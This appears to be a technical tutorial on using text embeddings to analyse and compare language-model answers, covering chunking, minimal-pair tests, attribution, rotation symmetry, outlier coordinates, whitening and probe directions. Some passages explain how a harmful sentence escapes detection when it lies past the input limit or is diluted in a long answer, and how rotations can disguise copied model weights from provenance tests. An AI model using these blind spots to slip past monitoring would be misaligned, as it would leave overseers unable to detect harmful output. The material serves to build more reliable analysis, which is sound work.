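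None of the seven datasets tests honesty or reasoning style, and MTEB's ten task types don't include either. Honesty is also harder to measure because it depends on what the writer believes and on facts outside the text. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" differ by one word, and nothing in the training described above pushes false statements as a group away from true ones. An analyst who wants to study honesty therefore needs her own labelled examples, whatever the model's benchmark score.

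### Sentence, paragraph or whole answer

Embedding models have a maximum input length and cut off any text beyond it. EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. The answers that Qiao and colleagues collected have a median length of 74 tokens and would fit easily. The transcript of a model working on a task for hours might not fit, and a harmful passage beyond the limit would not affect the embedding.

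The usual solution is to divide a long text into chunks and embed each one. Baidya (2026) describes several ways to do this in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*. Fixed-size chunks are easy to produce but can split a sentence in two. Overlapping chunks reduce that risk but store some text twice. Semantic chunking starts a new chunk where the similarity between neighbouring sentences drops sharply, which keeps topics together but takes more computation.

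Even when a text fits within the limit, a single vector can hide a small part of it. Suppose an answer has 40 sentences. The first 39 share the vector u, the last has the vector v, both vectors have length 1, and they are at right angles. The mean is

m = (39u + v) / 40

Since u · v = 0, the length of m is √(39² + 1²) / 40 = √1522 / 40. Its cosine similarity with each vector is therefore

cos(m, u) = 39 / √1522 ≈ 0.9997

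cos(m, v) = 1 / √1522 ≈ 0.026

If the last sentence were the only harmful one, the answer's vector would be almost identical to that of a harmless answer. A search for texts near v would miss it too. The effect grows quickly with length:

| Sentences in the text | Cosine with the shared vector | Cosine with the odd sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.110 |
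| 40 | 0.9997 | 0.026 |

The calculation is an idealisation. Sentences in a real answer have different vectors, and an embedding model processes them together, so attention could let a striking sentence influence the vectors of other tokens. Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, altered one sentence of an English text and checked whether embedding models still placed a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. Average accuracy was 15.4% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences on one collection of texts, and 16.0% lower on another. These losses are much smaller than the idealised figures might suggest, but the paragraphs were also much shorter than 40 sentences.

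Embedding each sentence separately avoids dilution. In the example, one of the 40 vectors would then match v exactly. The analyst still has to combine the 40 similarities, and averaging them would bring the dilution back. To find answers that contain anything harmful, she should take the highest similarity in each answer. An average is better for describing what an answer is mostly about.

Short pieces lose their context. For example, "You should do it tonight" could refer to backing up a computer or committing a burglary. In Baidya's retrieval tests, quality collapsed for every model when chunks had fewer than about 16 tokens, and it stopped improving at about 32. These figures may not apply to other kinds of analysis, but they are a reason to avoid very short fragments. The analyst could embed each sentence together with its neighbours, or embed both the whole answer and its parts.

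Splitting ten thousand answers of 40 sentences each gives 400,000 vectors, but sentences from the same answer tend to resemble each other. Treating the sentences as independent observations would make chance differences between the two versions look significant, so she should treat each answer as one observation when she calculates uncertainty.

### A test with minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one respect. It lets the analyst check whether her chosen model and unit of text respond to the property she wants to study. For each original text she needs an edited version that changes the property, and a paraphrase that preserves the meaning in different words. Suppose the original is "The doctor told the patient to take 2 tablets" and the paraphrase is "The physician instructed the patient to have two pills". The edited versions might be:

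| Change | Edited version |
|---|---|
| Negation | The doctor told the patient not to take 2 tablets. |
| Number | The doctor told the patient to take 20 tablets. |
| Speaker | The patient told the doctor to take 2 tablets. |
| Politeness | The doctor kindly asked the patient to take 2 tablets, please. |
| Length | The doctor told the patient to take 2 tablets, as doctors often do in cases of this kind. |

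The simplest check compares the original's distance to the edited version with its distance to the paraphrase. If the paraphrase is usually farther away, differences in wording will outweigh the property when she groups her answers. The test is demanding because the edited version shares nearly all its words with the original.

A fairer test starts from the paraphrase p and asks whether it is closer to the original o than to the edited version e:

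cos(p, o) > cos(p, e)

A space that doesn't represent the property would pass about half the time. With 100 originals, it would score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of tests, so a result of 58% is no evidence that the space represents the property. For length, by contrast, the analyst usually wants padding to make little difference, so she should look for a small distance between the original and the longer version.

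Michail and colleagues used the second design, with a translation in place of the paraphrase. Their software converted each English sentence into a graph of its meaning, changed one element of the graph, and generated a new sentence from it. A separate model filtered out edits that left the meaning intact. The 14 embedding models handled negation best. They had more trouble when the edit swapped who did what to whom, or replaced a word with its opposite or a specific word with a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird".

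Models still struggle with negation, however. Opitz and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Weller and colleagues in which most search models did no better than random at ranking documents that differed only by a negation. The tasks differ because a translation repeats all of the original's content, while a search query may contain only part of a document's content. Good results on one kind of text therefore can't replace a test on the analyst's own texts.

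Paraphrasing a text also moves its embedding, so this effect needs to be measured. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, had a language model rewrite the texts of 32 benchmark datasets in eight ways, including paraphrase, a change of formality, expansion, summary and translation. They ran the original tasks on the new texts. On English data, scores fell by 8.4 points on average, or 4.6 points without the translations. In three model families, larger models scored higher overall but lost about as much as smaller ones.

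Human raters gave the rewritten English texts an average of 4.09 out of 5 for making the change while preserving the meaning. For most kinds of rewriting, their ratings correlated only weakly (about −0.2) with how far the embedding moved, so even faithful rewrites could shift an embedding substantially. Some of the lost points may still reflect real changes in meaning. When raters judged the similarity of sentence pairs before and after paraphrasing, 12% of the paired ratings differed by more than one point on a scale from 0 to 5.

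The analyst should also record the cosine similarity of unrelated texts. Researchers have found that embeddings can crowd into a narrow cone, where even unrelated texts have high similarities. A drop from 0.95 to 0.90 would be large if unrelated pairs averaged 0.85, and small if they averaged 0.10.

### A test case with correct answers

Physical quantities are useful for testing embedding models because we know how they compare. For example, 1 metre equals 100 centimetres and is closer to 2 metres than to 15 kilometres, whereas nobody can say exactly how far apart a polite and a rude refusal should be. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, used such quantities to test 24 embedding models, from early BERT-based encoders to models built from recent language models.

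They embedded short phrases such as "5 meters" for length, mass, volume and time. The numbers covered five ranges, including 0 to 10, values up to 100,000, and negative numbers, with about 20 steps in each. They took each phrase in turn as an anchor and checked whether the model ranked the others by similarity in the right order. For example, "2 meters" should be more similar to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters".

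The main measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the order is entirely correct, 0 on average for a random order and −1 if it is reversed. The average across all the models was 0.36, which means about 68% of comparisons were correct ((1 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.68), compared with 50% for random guessing.

In a second experiment, they embedded 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals. They compared the similarity of the embeddings with two other quantities: how alike the numbers look, measured by how many single-character edits turn one into the other, and how close the numbers are in value. The last two columns give Kendall's τ for each:

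| Model | Correct comparisons | τ with appearance | τ with value |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 75.4% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 71.8% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 69.4% | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 68.8% | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 62.9% | 0.52 | 0.03 |

Similarity followed the text of the numbers more closely than their value in 19 of the 24 models. Both models that the paper examines in detail placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", presumably because the first two share ".5". They were also poor at matching numerals with words and at converting units. The best conversion, between seconds and milliseconds in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, reached a similarity of only about 0.9. Larger and newer models were not consistently better. Of the three Qwen models, the one with 4 billion parameters ordered the phrases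 best, and the largest, with 8 billion, did slightly worse than the smallest.

Cosine similarity gives all coordinates a fixed role, so it might miss information about physical distance that the vectors contain. To check, Opitz and Michail trained a linear probe to predict physical distance from the differences between the coordinates of two embeddings. On held-out phrases, the average τ rose only from 0.33 to 0.36, and no model exceeded 0.52. Reweighting the coordinates did not solve the problem for most models, although cosine partly hid the information in some, such as the older e5-large-v2, which improved from 0.36 to 0.48.

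The phrases had no surrounding sentence, and a model might embed a dose in a medical answer differently from a bare number. Still, the analyst should not expect embeddings to reliably separate "5 mg" from "50 mg". If doses or dates matter, she can extract them with ordinary code and compare them directly.

### Tracing a similarity score to pairs of tokens

When two texts have an unexpectedly high similarity, the analyst may want to know which words are responsible. This is easy for a model that only averages fixed token vectors. Suppose one text has the tokens "suitcase" (2, 0) and "light" (0, 2), and the other has "bag" (2, 1) and "heavy" (1, −1). The averages are (1, 1) and (1.5, 0), and their dot product is 1.5. Dividing the dot product of each pair of tokens by 4, the number of pairs, gives its exact contribution:

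| | bag | heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **suitcase** | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **light** | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The four contributions add up to 1.5. Here "suitcase" and "bag" contribute most, while "light" and "heavy" reduce the score.

In a transformer, attention mixes information between tokens, so each final token vector no longer represents a single word. A table of similarities between those vectors can show which positions match, but may mislead readers about which words caused the match. Opitz and colleagues describe two methods that trace the computation back to the input.

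Integrated Jacobians start from a text's input vectors x and a reference input r that contains no useful information. A Jacobian is a table of how much each coordinate of the embedding changes when each input number changes slightly. The method averages this table over many small steps from r to x. The averaged table, J, then accounts for the full difference between the two embeddings:

E(x) − E(r) = J(x − r)

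Here E(x) is the embedding of x. Applying this to two texts, a and b, and taking the dot product gives one term for each pair of tokens:

[E(a) − E(r)] · [E(b) − E(r)] = Σᵢ Σⱼ [Jₐ,ᵢ(aᵢ − rᵢ)] · [J_b,ⱼ(bⱼ − rⱼ)]

The index i runs over the tokens of the first text and j over those of the second. The left side equals E(a) · E(b) if the reference's embedding is zero, which it isn't in ordinary models. An exact version of the method therefore requires some fine-tuning. In one example with 50 steps, the contributions added up to the similarity score of 0.618 with an error of 0.001. An approximate version works on unmodified models.

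BiLRP also produces a table of token pairs, but it replaces the averaged Jacobians with layer-wise relevance propagation. This procedure starts from one coordinate of the embedding and works backwards through the network, using a fixed rule at each layer to divide the coordinate's value among that layer's inputs. BiLRP repeats it for every coordinate of both embeddings, then multiplies the two resulting tables.

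Both methods need a backward pass through the network for each coordinate of each text, or 8,192 passes for a pair of texts with 4,096 coordinates each. That is practical for a few puzzling pairs, but not for every comparison among 20,000 answers. For long texts, the table of token pairs would also be too large to read without a further summary.

Contributions that add up to the right score may not explain it correctly, because a different reference input or propagation rule can divide the same score differently. Opitz and colleagues warn against treating any of these methods as the true and only explanation, and recommend using the results to generate hypotheses. If a table suggests that two answers are similar because both mention a doctor, the analyst can test this by replacing "doctor" with another word and checking whether the similarity falls.

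### How much wording a vector retains

A vector can contain details that have little effect on the cosine. Morris and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, which introduced a method called vec2text. They trained a language model to guess a text from its embedding. The system embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding, corrects the guess and repeats. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, including their word order.

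An embedding has enough room to store a 32-token text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, such a text contains at most 500 bits of information, while an embedding of 768 numbers at 16 bits each has 12,288 bits. Longer texts are harder to recover, so the result does not show that an embedding preserves every sentence of a long answer.

Anyone who stores embeddings of private conversations should therefore protect them as carefully as the conversations themselves. Withholding the embedding model's name may not be enough. Schechter Vera and colleagues note that researchers can translate embeddings from one model's space into another's, even without matching texts or access to the original models.

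If a short text can be recovered exactly from its embedding, the embedding must distinguish "take 2 tablets" from "take 20 tablets", even if the two have almost the same cosine similarity to everything else. But vec2text uses a large trained network to extract the difference, and the linear probes in Opitz and Michail's experiment recovered little about quantities. When a minimal-pair test fails, the vector may still encode the property, and the analyst can train a probe on labelled examples to check whether the property is encoded in a form she can use.

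## What the individual coordinates mean

In most embedding models, an individual coordinate probably has no particular meaning, because the contrastive loss is the same for every choice of axes. Exceptions arise when a network or its training procedure handles the coordinates one at a time. Suppose an analyst sorts 10,000 embedded answers by coordinate 417 and finds that most of the top twenty give medical advice. This is only weak evidence that the coordinate stands for medical advice, since annotators found the top texts along random directions in BERT just as coherent.

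### Rotating every embedding

A matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying by Q rotates the space, and may also reflect it. For any two embeddings a and b,

(Qa) · (Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = aᵀb = a · b

Setting b equal to a shows that rotation also preserves lengths, and therefore cosines. InfoNCE depends on the embeddings only through their cosines, so applying the same rotation to all of them leaves the loss unchanged for every batch.

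A rotation by 45 degrees turns (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2). Here is its effect on two embeddings:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text a | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| Text b | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.141, 0.990) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The cosine after the rotation is 0.707 × (−0.141) + 0.707 × 0.990 = 0.6, as before, but all four coordinates have changed. Text b's value on the first axis went from fairly high to slightly negative, so an axis label that suited b before the rotation would no longer suit it.

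The argument matters in practice only if the network can produce the rotated embeddings. A model that ends with a projection matrix W, such as EmbeddingGemma, can produce them if W is replaced by QW, where Q is the rotation. Developers usually initialise W with independent random numbers from a normal distribution, which makes W and QW equally likely starting points. If the training procedure also treats all rotations alike, every set of axes is equally likely after training, and the direction of coordinate 417 is an arbitrary result of the random starting values.

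Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found this kind of accident in the hidden states of language models about the size of GPT-2. He trained two models from different random starts and aligned them by the directions they use to choose the next token. Their directions for the same concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. In other runs he inserted a fixed random rotation partway through the network before training, and the models reached the same quality across 25 runs with 13 different rotations.

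### Rotations inside a transformer

The same freedom exists deeper in the network. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, wanted to tell whether one open model was secretly derived from another, so they worked out how a copier could disguise the weights without changing the output. Suppose a layer multiplies a hidden state x by a matrix M. If the copier rotates the hidden state to Qx, he can replace M with MQᵀ:

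(MQᵀ)(Qx) = Mx

Someone can rotate the tokens' starting vectors and every matrix whose result the network adds back to the hidden state, and adjust each layer so that it computes the same numbers as before. Zhu and colleagues proved that a model with Llama's architecture gives the same output after these changes.

The proof has to account for normalisation. Before each attention and feed-forward step, Llama divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation does not change. It then multiplies each coordinate by a separate learned number, called a gain. Unequal gains would break the symmetry by stretching some axes more than others, but the copier can move them into the next matrix. The theorem does not cover BERT, because BERT's normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates and its gains act directly on the vector that passes from layer to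 layer.

| Part of a Llama-type model | Changes that leave the output the same |
|---|---|
| Hidden states between layers | Any rotation, with matching changes to the surrounding matrices |
| Normalisation gains | Any nonzero values, if the next matrix compensates |
| Units inside the feed-forward step | Any reordering, with matching changes to the matrices on either side |

Zhu and colleagues applied such a disguise to Llama 2 and compared the result with the original. One of their tests pairs the rows of two models' weight matrices by cosine similarity. For Vicuna, an ordinary fine-tuned version of Llama 2, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is overwhelming evidence of common origin. For the disguised copy of Llama 2, the p-value was 0.517, about what an unrelated model would give. Two networks can therefore compute the same function even when their individual coordinates show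 no visible similarity.

### What makes some axes special

The units inside the feed-forward step can be reordered but not rotated, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that result by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707). If the rotation comes first, (1, −1) becomes (1.414, 0), which the function doesn't change. The results differ, so rotating the units would change what the network computes. Researchers say that a part of a network has a privileged basis when its axes differ from other directions in this way. A privileged basis is a reason to expect properties to line up with the axes, but it doesn't guarantee that any will.

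Embeddings come from the hidden states, which can be rotated, but the last step can still single out particular axes. If a model applies its final gains with no projection after them, no later matrix can absorb the gains or rotate the embedding.

The optimiser, the rule that turns the slope of the loss into changes to the weights, also matters. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its slope, so rotating the problem rotates the path in the same way. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's slope, which on the first step leaves only the slope's sign. If the slopes for two weights are (0.6, 0.8), Adam's first update lies along (1, 1), ignoring its size and the overall minus sign. If we first rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the slopes become (−0.141, 0.990) and the update lies along (−1, 1). In the original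 axes, this is the direction (0, 1), which is 45 degrees away from the update without the rotation.

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside each attention head. The two models stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the matrix products that determine their attention weights differed by 56%. A version of Adam with one step size for all weights kept them equivalent, so the separate step sizes caused the divergence. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs still makes no difference to Adam, so there is no reason for a property to land on coordinate 417 instead of coordinate 12.

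The axes also affect how well Adam works. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, a 2024 paper, reports that Adam performed worse after a random rotation of the weight space, and that rotating all the weights together did more harm than rotating each layer separately. Neither paper covers embedding models or what individual axes represent, so they show only that the rotation argument is not conclusive for models trained with Adam.

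### Outlier coordinates

The clearest sign of special axes in older transformers is that a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, examined two of them in BERT, coordinates 308 and 381. They disabled each one by setting its gain and offset to zero in every layer, which changed just 48 of the model's 110 million parameters when they disabled both. They then tested the model on several tasks, including whether one sentence follows from another (inference) and how similar two sentences are:

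| Coordinates disabled | Inference accuracy | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Two at random | 84.5 | 88.9 |
| 308 | 81.4 | 56.9 |
| 381 | 73.2 | 78.1 |
| 308 and 381 | 58.4 | 35.7 |

A coordinate can be very important without having a meaning that would help an analyst describe a text. These two, for example, don't stand for a topic or a tone. Their size in the hidden states correlated with how often a token occurs in BERT's training data, far more strongly than the size of random coordinates did. Without them, BERT's attention also lost its usual focus on punctuation and special tokens. In a second BERT, trained by other researchers from a different random start, the outliers were at 218 and 674, so a coordinate's number does not carry over to another copy of the model.

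The Adam optimiser is a likely cause of the outliers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists the choice of optimiser as a suspected source, and *From Attention to Activation* (2024) tests this directly by changing Adam to track gradients in a rotated set of axes instead of the model's own. This change almost eliminated the outliers.

A coordinate with unusually large values can dominate cosine similarity. The vectors (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) would have a similarity of 0 if only their first two coordinates counted, but the third raises it to 100/101 ≈ 0.99. An analyst can check for such coordinates by calculating each one's average and spread over her texts. If a handful of the 4,096 coordinates account for most of the vectors' squared length, her similarity scores depend mainly on them.

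Matryoshka training creates a milder difference, between blocks of coordinates but not within them. Even without Matryoshka training, an embedding can usually lose many of its coordinates. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that some models' classification and clustering scores stayed high with only the first several coordinates. Scores for retrieval and semantic similarity fell more steadily, although one model lost only about 1.5 points on retrieval with 512 coordinates, roughly 14% of the total. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), Takeshita and colleagues found that removing up to half of the coordinates at random did little harm. We would expect this if the information were spread over arbitrary axes, but it doesn't rule out meaningful coordinates that repeat one another's information.

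### Anisotropy, centring and whitening

Embeddings are anisotropic when they favour some directions over others, so that even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. There is a quick way to measure this. If all the embeddings have length 1, the average cosine over all pairs, counting each text paired with itself, equals the squared length of the average embedding:

|(1/n) Σ xᵢ|² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · xⱼ

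If the average embedding has length 0.7, for example, the average cosine between pairs of texts is 0.49. This average includes each text paired with itself, but with thousands of texts those pairs make almost no difference.

In *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) found anisotropy in the hidden states of most of the transformers they examined, including models that process speech or single characters. One explanation is that training on text with many rare tokens pushes all the vectors in a common direction. This explanation fits models that use ordinary tokens fairly well, but the character-based models were just as anisotropic, and in several speech and image models the average cosine did not track the length of the average vector. Godey and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism itself causes anisotropy. The effect may be weaker in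 embeddings than in hidden states, because contrastive training pushes unrelated texts apart.

The simplest correction is centring, which subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. Their average is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Centring removes what all the texts share and leaves the straight-line distances between them unchanged. An analyst comparing two versions of a model should subtract the same average from both sets of answers. Centring each set separately would delete the average difference between the versions, which may be what she is looking for.

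Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same spread. It starts from the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary together, and writes it as Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions along which the texts vary independently in the sense of having zero correlation, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each one. The whitened embedding is

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

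where μ is the average embedding. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 along the first direction and 1 along the second, and two centred texts are at (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101 ≈ 0.98. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0.

If the first direction reflects topic and the second reflects tone, whitening makes the difference in tone much easier to see. It also magnifies directions that contain only noise. The calculation needs more texts than coordinates, because otherwise some directions have no measured variance and the formula divides by zero. It works with 10,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates, but the smallest variances will be unreliable, so the analyst may want to drop the directions with the least variance before whitening.

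Whitening doesn't give the individual axes a meaning either. If we rotate whitened embeddings, their covariance matrix is still the identity, so infinitely many sets of axes satisfy the definition of whitening.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Stretching an axis can change the cosine between two vectors, although rotating the space does not. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus pointed out in 2024 that some models don't determine how much each axis is stretched, so the cosines between their vectors are partly arbitrary. Their example was a recommender system that uses the dot product of a user vector and a film vector to predict how much the user will like the film.

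Suppose the user is (2, 1) and two films are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions, which are dot products, are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we divide the user's first coordinate by 10 and multiply the films' by 10, the user becomes (0.2, 1) and the films become (10, 1) and (10, −1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.98. Stretching the second axis instead would make it −0.98. If training rewards only accurate predictions, and any penalty on large weights is unaffected by the stretching, the data don't determine which of these similarities is right.

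The objection is weaker for most current embedding models. InfoNCE uses cosines directly, and the same network embeds both texts, so stretching an axis would change the loss. The objection does apply to a reader model's hidden states. Zhu and colleagues' construction shows that, in a Llama-type model, someone could replace the final gains with almost any other values and adjust the output matrix to compensate. The model would generate exactly the same text, but the cosines between its final normalised hidden states would change. Analysts should therefore test those cosines against human judgements or labelled pairs before relying on them.

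### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes in the data instead of accepting the ones the model supplies. The standard illustration is a room with several people talking and several microphones. Each microphone records a mixture of all the voices, and ICA recovers the separate voices from the recordings. Applied to embeddings, it treats each coordinate as a microphone:

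S = XA

Each row of X is a text's embedding, each column of S is a recovered component, and A is the matrix of weights that separates them. A typical algorithm first whitens the embeddings, then chooses the rotation that makes the components as independent as possible, usually by looking for directions where the values are far from a bell curve. For example, a component might be near zero for most texts and large for a few. Rotating all the embeddings beforehand can change only the order and signs of the components, so they depend on how the texts are arranged, not on the model's own axes. The method fails if more than one of the underlying components follows a bell curve, because rotating those components would make no detectable difference.

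In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) applied ICA to 25 embedding models. They used datasets of paired texts, such as English sentences and their translations, and extracted 32 components from each. They then calculated how much each component differed, on average, between the two texts in a pair. If a model represents language along a single direction, one component should account for most of the difference between a sentence and its translation.

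One component stood out clearly for English and French in multilingual-e5-large-instruct, but none did in EmbeddingGemma. Myntti and colleagues measured how concentrated the differences were and compared this with each model's benchmark score. For translation into ten languages, the rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.95, where 1 means the two measures rank the models identically. The correlation was 0.81 for science questions and their answers, −0.16 to 0.76 for questions and answers from websites, depending on the language, and 0.18 for summaries of documents. Models with higher benchmark scores thus tend to separate languages along few directions, but the pattern is less consistent for other relationships between texts.

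To interpret the leading components, the team looked for the words with the highest and lowest values. For the science questions in one model, the words at one end included "rope", "worm" and "meters", which resemble answers, and those at the other included "education", "opinions" and "policies". The words from several other datasets had no recognisable theme. The components were fairly repeatable. When the team ran ICA eight times for each combination of four models and ten languages, the leading component was stable for all ten languages in two of the models, nine in the third and seven in the fourth.

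A result from llama-embed-nemotron-8b, a recent embedding model, bears directly on coordinate 417. A single raw coordinate had by far the largest weight in the component that separated English from Finnish, and two coordinates dominated the component that separated Japanese questions from their answers. Myntti and colleagues conclude that these tasks rely on only one or two coordinates. They may be right, but a coordinate's contribution also depends on how much it varies, and they did not test the effect of deleting the coordinates. Although they show only these two cases, the results are a reason to check a new model for meaningful coordinates instead of assuming that there are none.

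### How to test a coordinate

The quickest way to check whether individual coordinates are meaningful is to rotate the embeddings and repeat the analysis. Standard software can generate a random orthogonal matrix, and multiplying 10,000 embeddings by it takes seconds. Nearest neighbours and groups based on cosine or distance will stay the same, apart from rounding, but the lists of highest-scoring texts for each coordinate will change. If the new lists are as easy to label as the old ones, the original axes are no more meaningful than random ones.

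Retraining the model from another random start shows whether the axis itself is repeatable. Coordinate numbering is arbitrary, so the analyst embeds the same texts with both models and looks for the new coordinate whose values correlate best with the old coordinate 417. Some coordinate will always match fairly well, so she then rotates the new embeddings and repeats the search for comparison. A much better match before the rotation than after it suggests that both training runs arrived at the same axis. Few analysts can afford to retrain an embedding model, and developers rarely release several versions that differ only in their random start. A later section describes ways to compare whole models without matching their axes.

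Deleting a coordinate shows how much a task depends on it. The analyst sets the coordinate to zero for every text, scales the embeddings back to length 1 and repeats the task. For comparison, she does the same for a hundred other coordinates chosen at random. In an embedding with 4,096 equally important coordinates, each accounts for about 0.02% of the squared length, so deleting one should have almost no effect. A large drop in performance suggests that the coordinate is either an outlier or specialised. Disabling coordinates 308 and 381 in BERT caused large drops even though neither represents a topic or a tone, so the analyst still has to find out what her coordinate responds to.

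To check whether a coordinate is more meaningful than a random direction, an analyst can write a label for it from the texts with the highest values, then test the label on texts she hasn't used. A person or language model, given only the label and two new texts, guesses which text has the higher value on the coordinate. She repeats the whole procedure, including the labelling, for a few hundred random directions. If the label for coordinate 417 gives 75% correct guesses and labels for random directions average 74%, the label describes the coordinate reasonably well, but the coordinate is no more meaningful than a typical random direction.

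She also has to account for how she chose the coordinate. If she tests all 4,096 and counts any that score higher than 99% of random directions, about 41 will pass by chance. She chose coordinate 417 because its top texts had a theme, so she should test it again on a new set of answers.

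## Finding a meaningful direction from labelled examples

An analyst can measure a property of texts even if no single coordinate matches it. She collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, then computes the direction that separates the two groups. For example, she might suspect that the new version of her language model hedges more than the old one, with phrases such as "this may depend on your situation".

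### From matched pairs to a score

The simplest procedure has five steps:

1. Write a few hundred pairs of answers on many topics. One answer in each pair hedges, and the other makes the same point plainly, in the same format and at about the same length.
2. Embed every answer with the same model and instruction.
3. Subtract the plain answer's embedding from the hedged one's in each pair, and average the differences.
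4. Project new answers onto this average direction.
5. Test the scores on pairs about topics that played no part in step 3.

If hᵢ and pᵢ are the embeddings of the hedged and plain answers in pair i, and there are N pairs, the direction is

w = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ − pᵢ), ŵ = w / |w|

The average of the differences equals the difference between the two groups' averages, so researchers call it the difference-of-means direction. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) recommends using pairs of extreme opposites. Here, that means pairing very cautious answers with very confident ones.

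The score of a new text x needs a zero point. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) uses the midpoint m between the two averages:

s(x) = ŵ · (x − m)

Take two pairs of three-dimensional vectors, left unscaled to keep the numbers simple:

| Topic | Plain | Hedged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | (4, 1, 0) | (7, 5, 1) | (3, 4, 1) |
| Tax | (0, 1, 4) | (3, 5, 3) | (3, 4, −1) |

The average difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so ŵ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third coordinate changes in opposite directions in the two pairs and cancels. The midpoint is (3.5, 3, 2), and a new answer at (5, 4, 9) scores 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.7, which puts it on the hedged side. An answer at (3.5, 3, 9) scores 0 even though it is 7 units from the midpoint. A text that scores near zero is therefore balanced on this one property but may be unlike any of the examples in other ways.

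The method also works without pairs if the two groups of examples are similar, on average, in everything except the labelled property. In *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) computed a sentiment direction from 204 positive and 168 negative sentences from Danish and English literature. On other sentences from the same collection, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for the best existing tool they tested. The collection contains hymns, Andersen's fairy tales, Hemingway's prose and Plath's poetry. If most of the positive sentences were from hymns, the direction would partly measure whether a text resembles a hymn. Adding more sentences in the same proportions would not prevent this, but using matched pairs would.

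### How well the scores rank texts

Suppose the hedged and plain answers' scores both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 1.5 apart. If we draw one answer from each group at random, the difference between their scores has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = √2. The hedged answer scores higher with probability

Φ(1.5 / √2) ≈ Φ(1.06) ≈ 0.86

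where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This probability is the AUROC, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. Sorting single answers with a cut-off at the midpoint is harder and succeeds with probability Φ(1.5 / 2) ≈ 0.77.

| Gap in standard deviations | Random pair ranked correctly | Single answer sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 60% |
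| 1.0 | 76% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 77% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 84% |
| 3.0 | 98% | 93% |

A direction that is too weak to judge single answers can still be used to detect a change in the average score. With 10,000 independent answers from each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √2 / 100 ≈ 0.014 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would be about seven standard errors. An equally small shift from another cause, such as a change in answer length, would look just as significant.

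In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Czech searches on a cancer centre's website. They wanted to catch urgent queries before an AI assistant answered them. Few real queries were urgent, so they had a language model rewrite harmless queries as urgent ones on the same topic, and a second model checked the rewrites. No topic appeared in both the training set and a test set.

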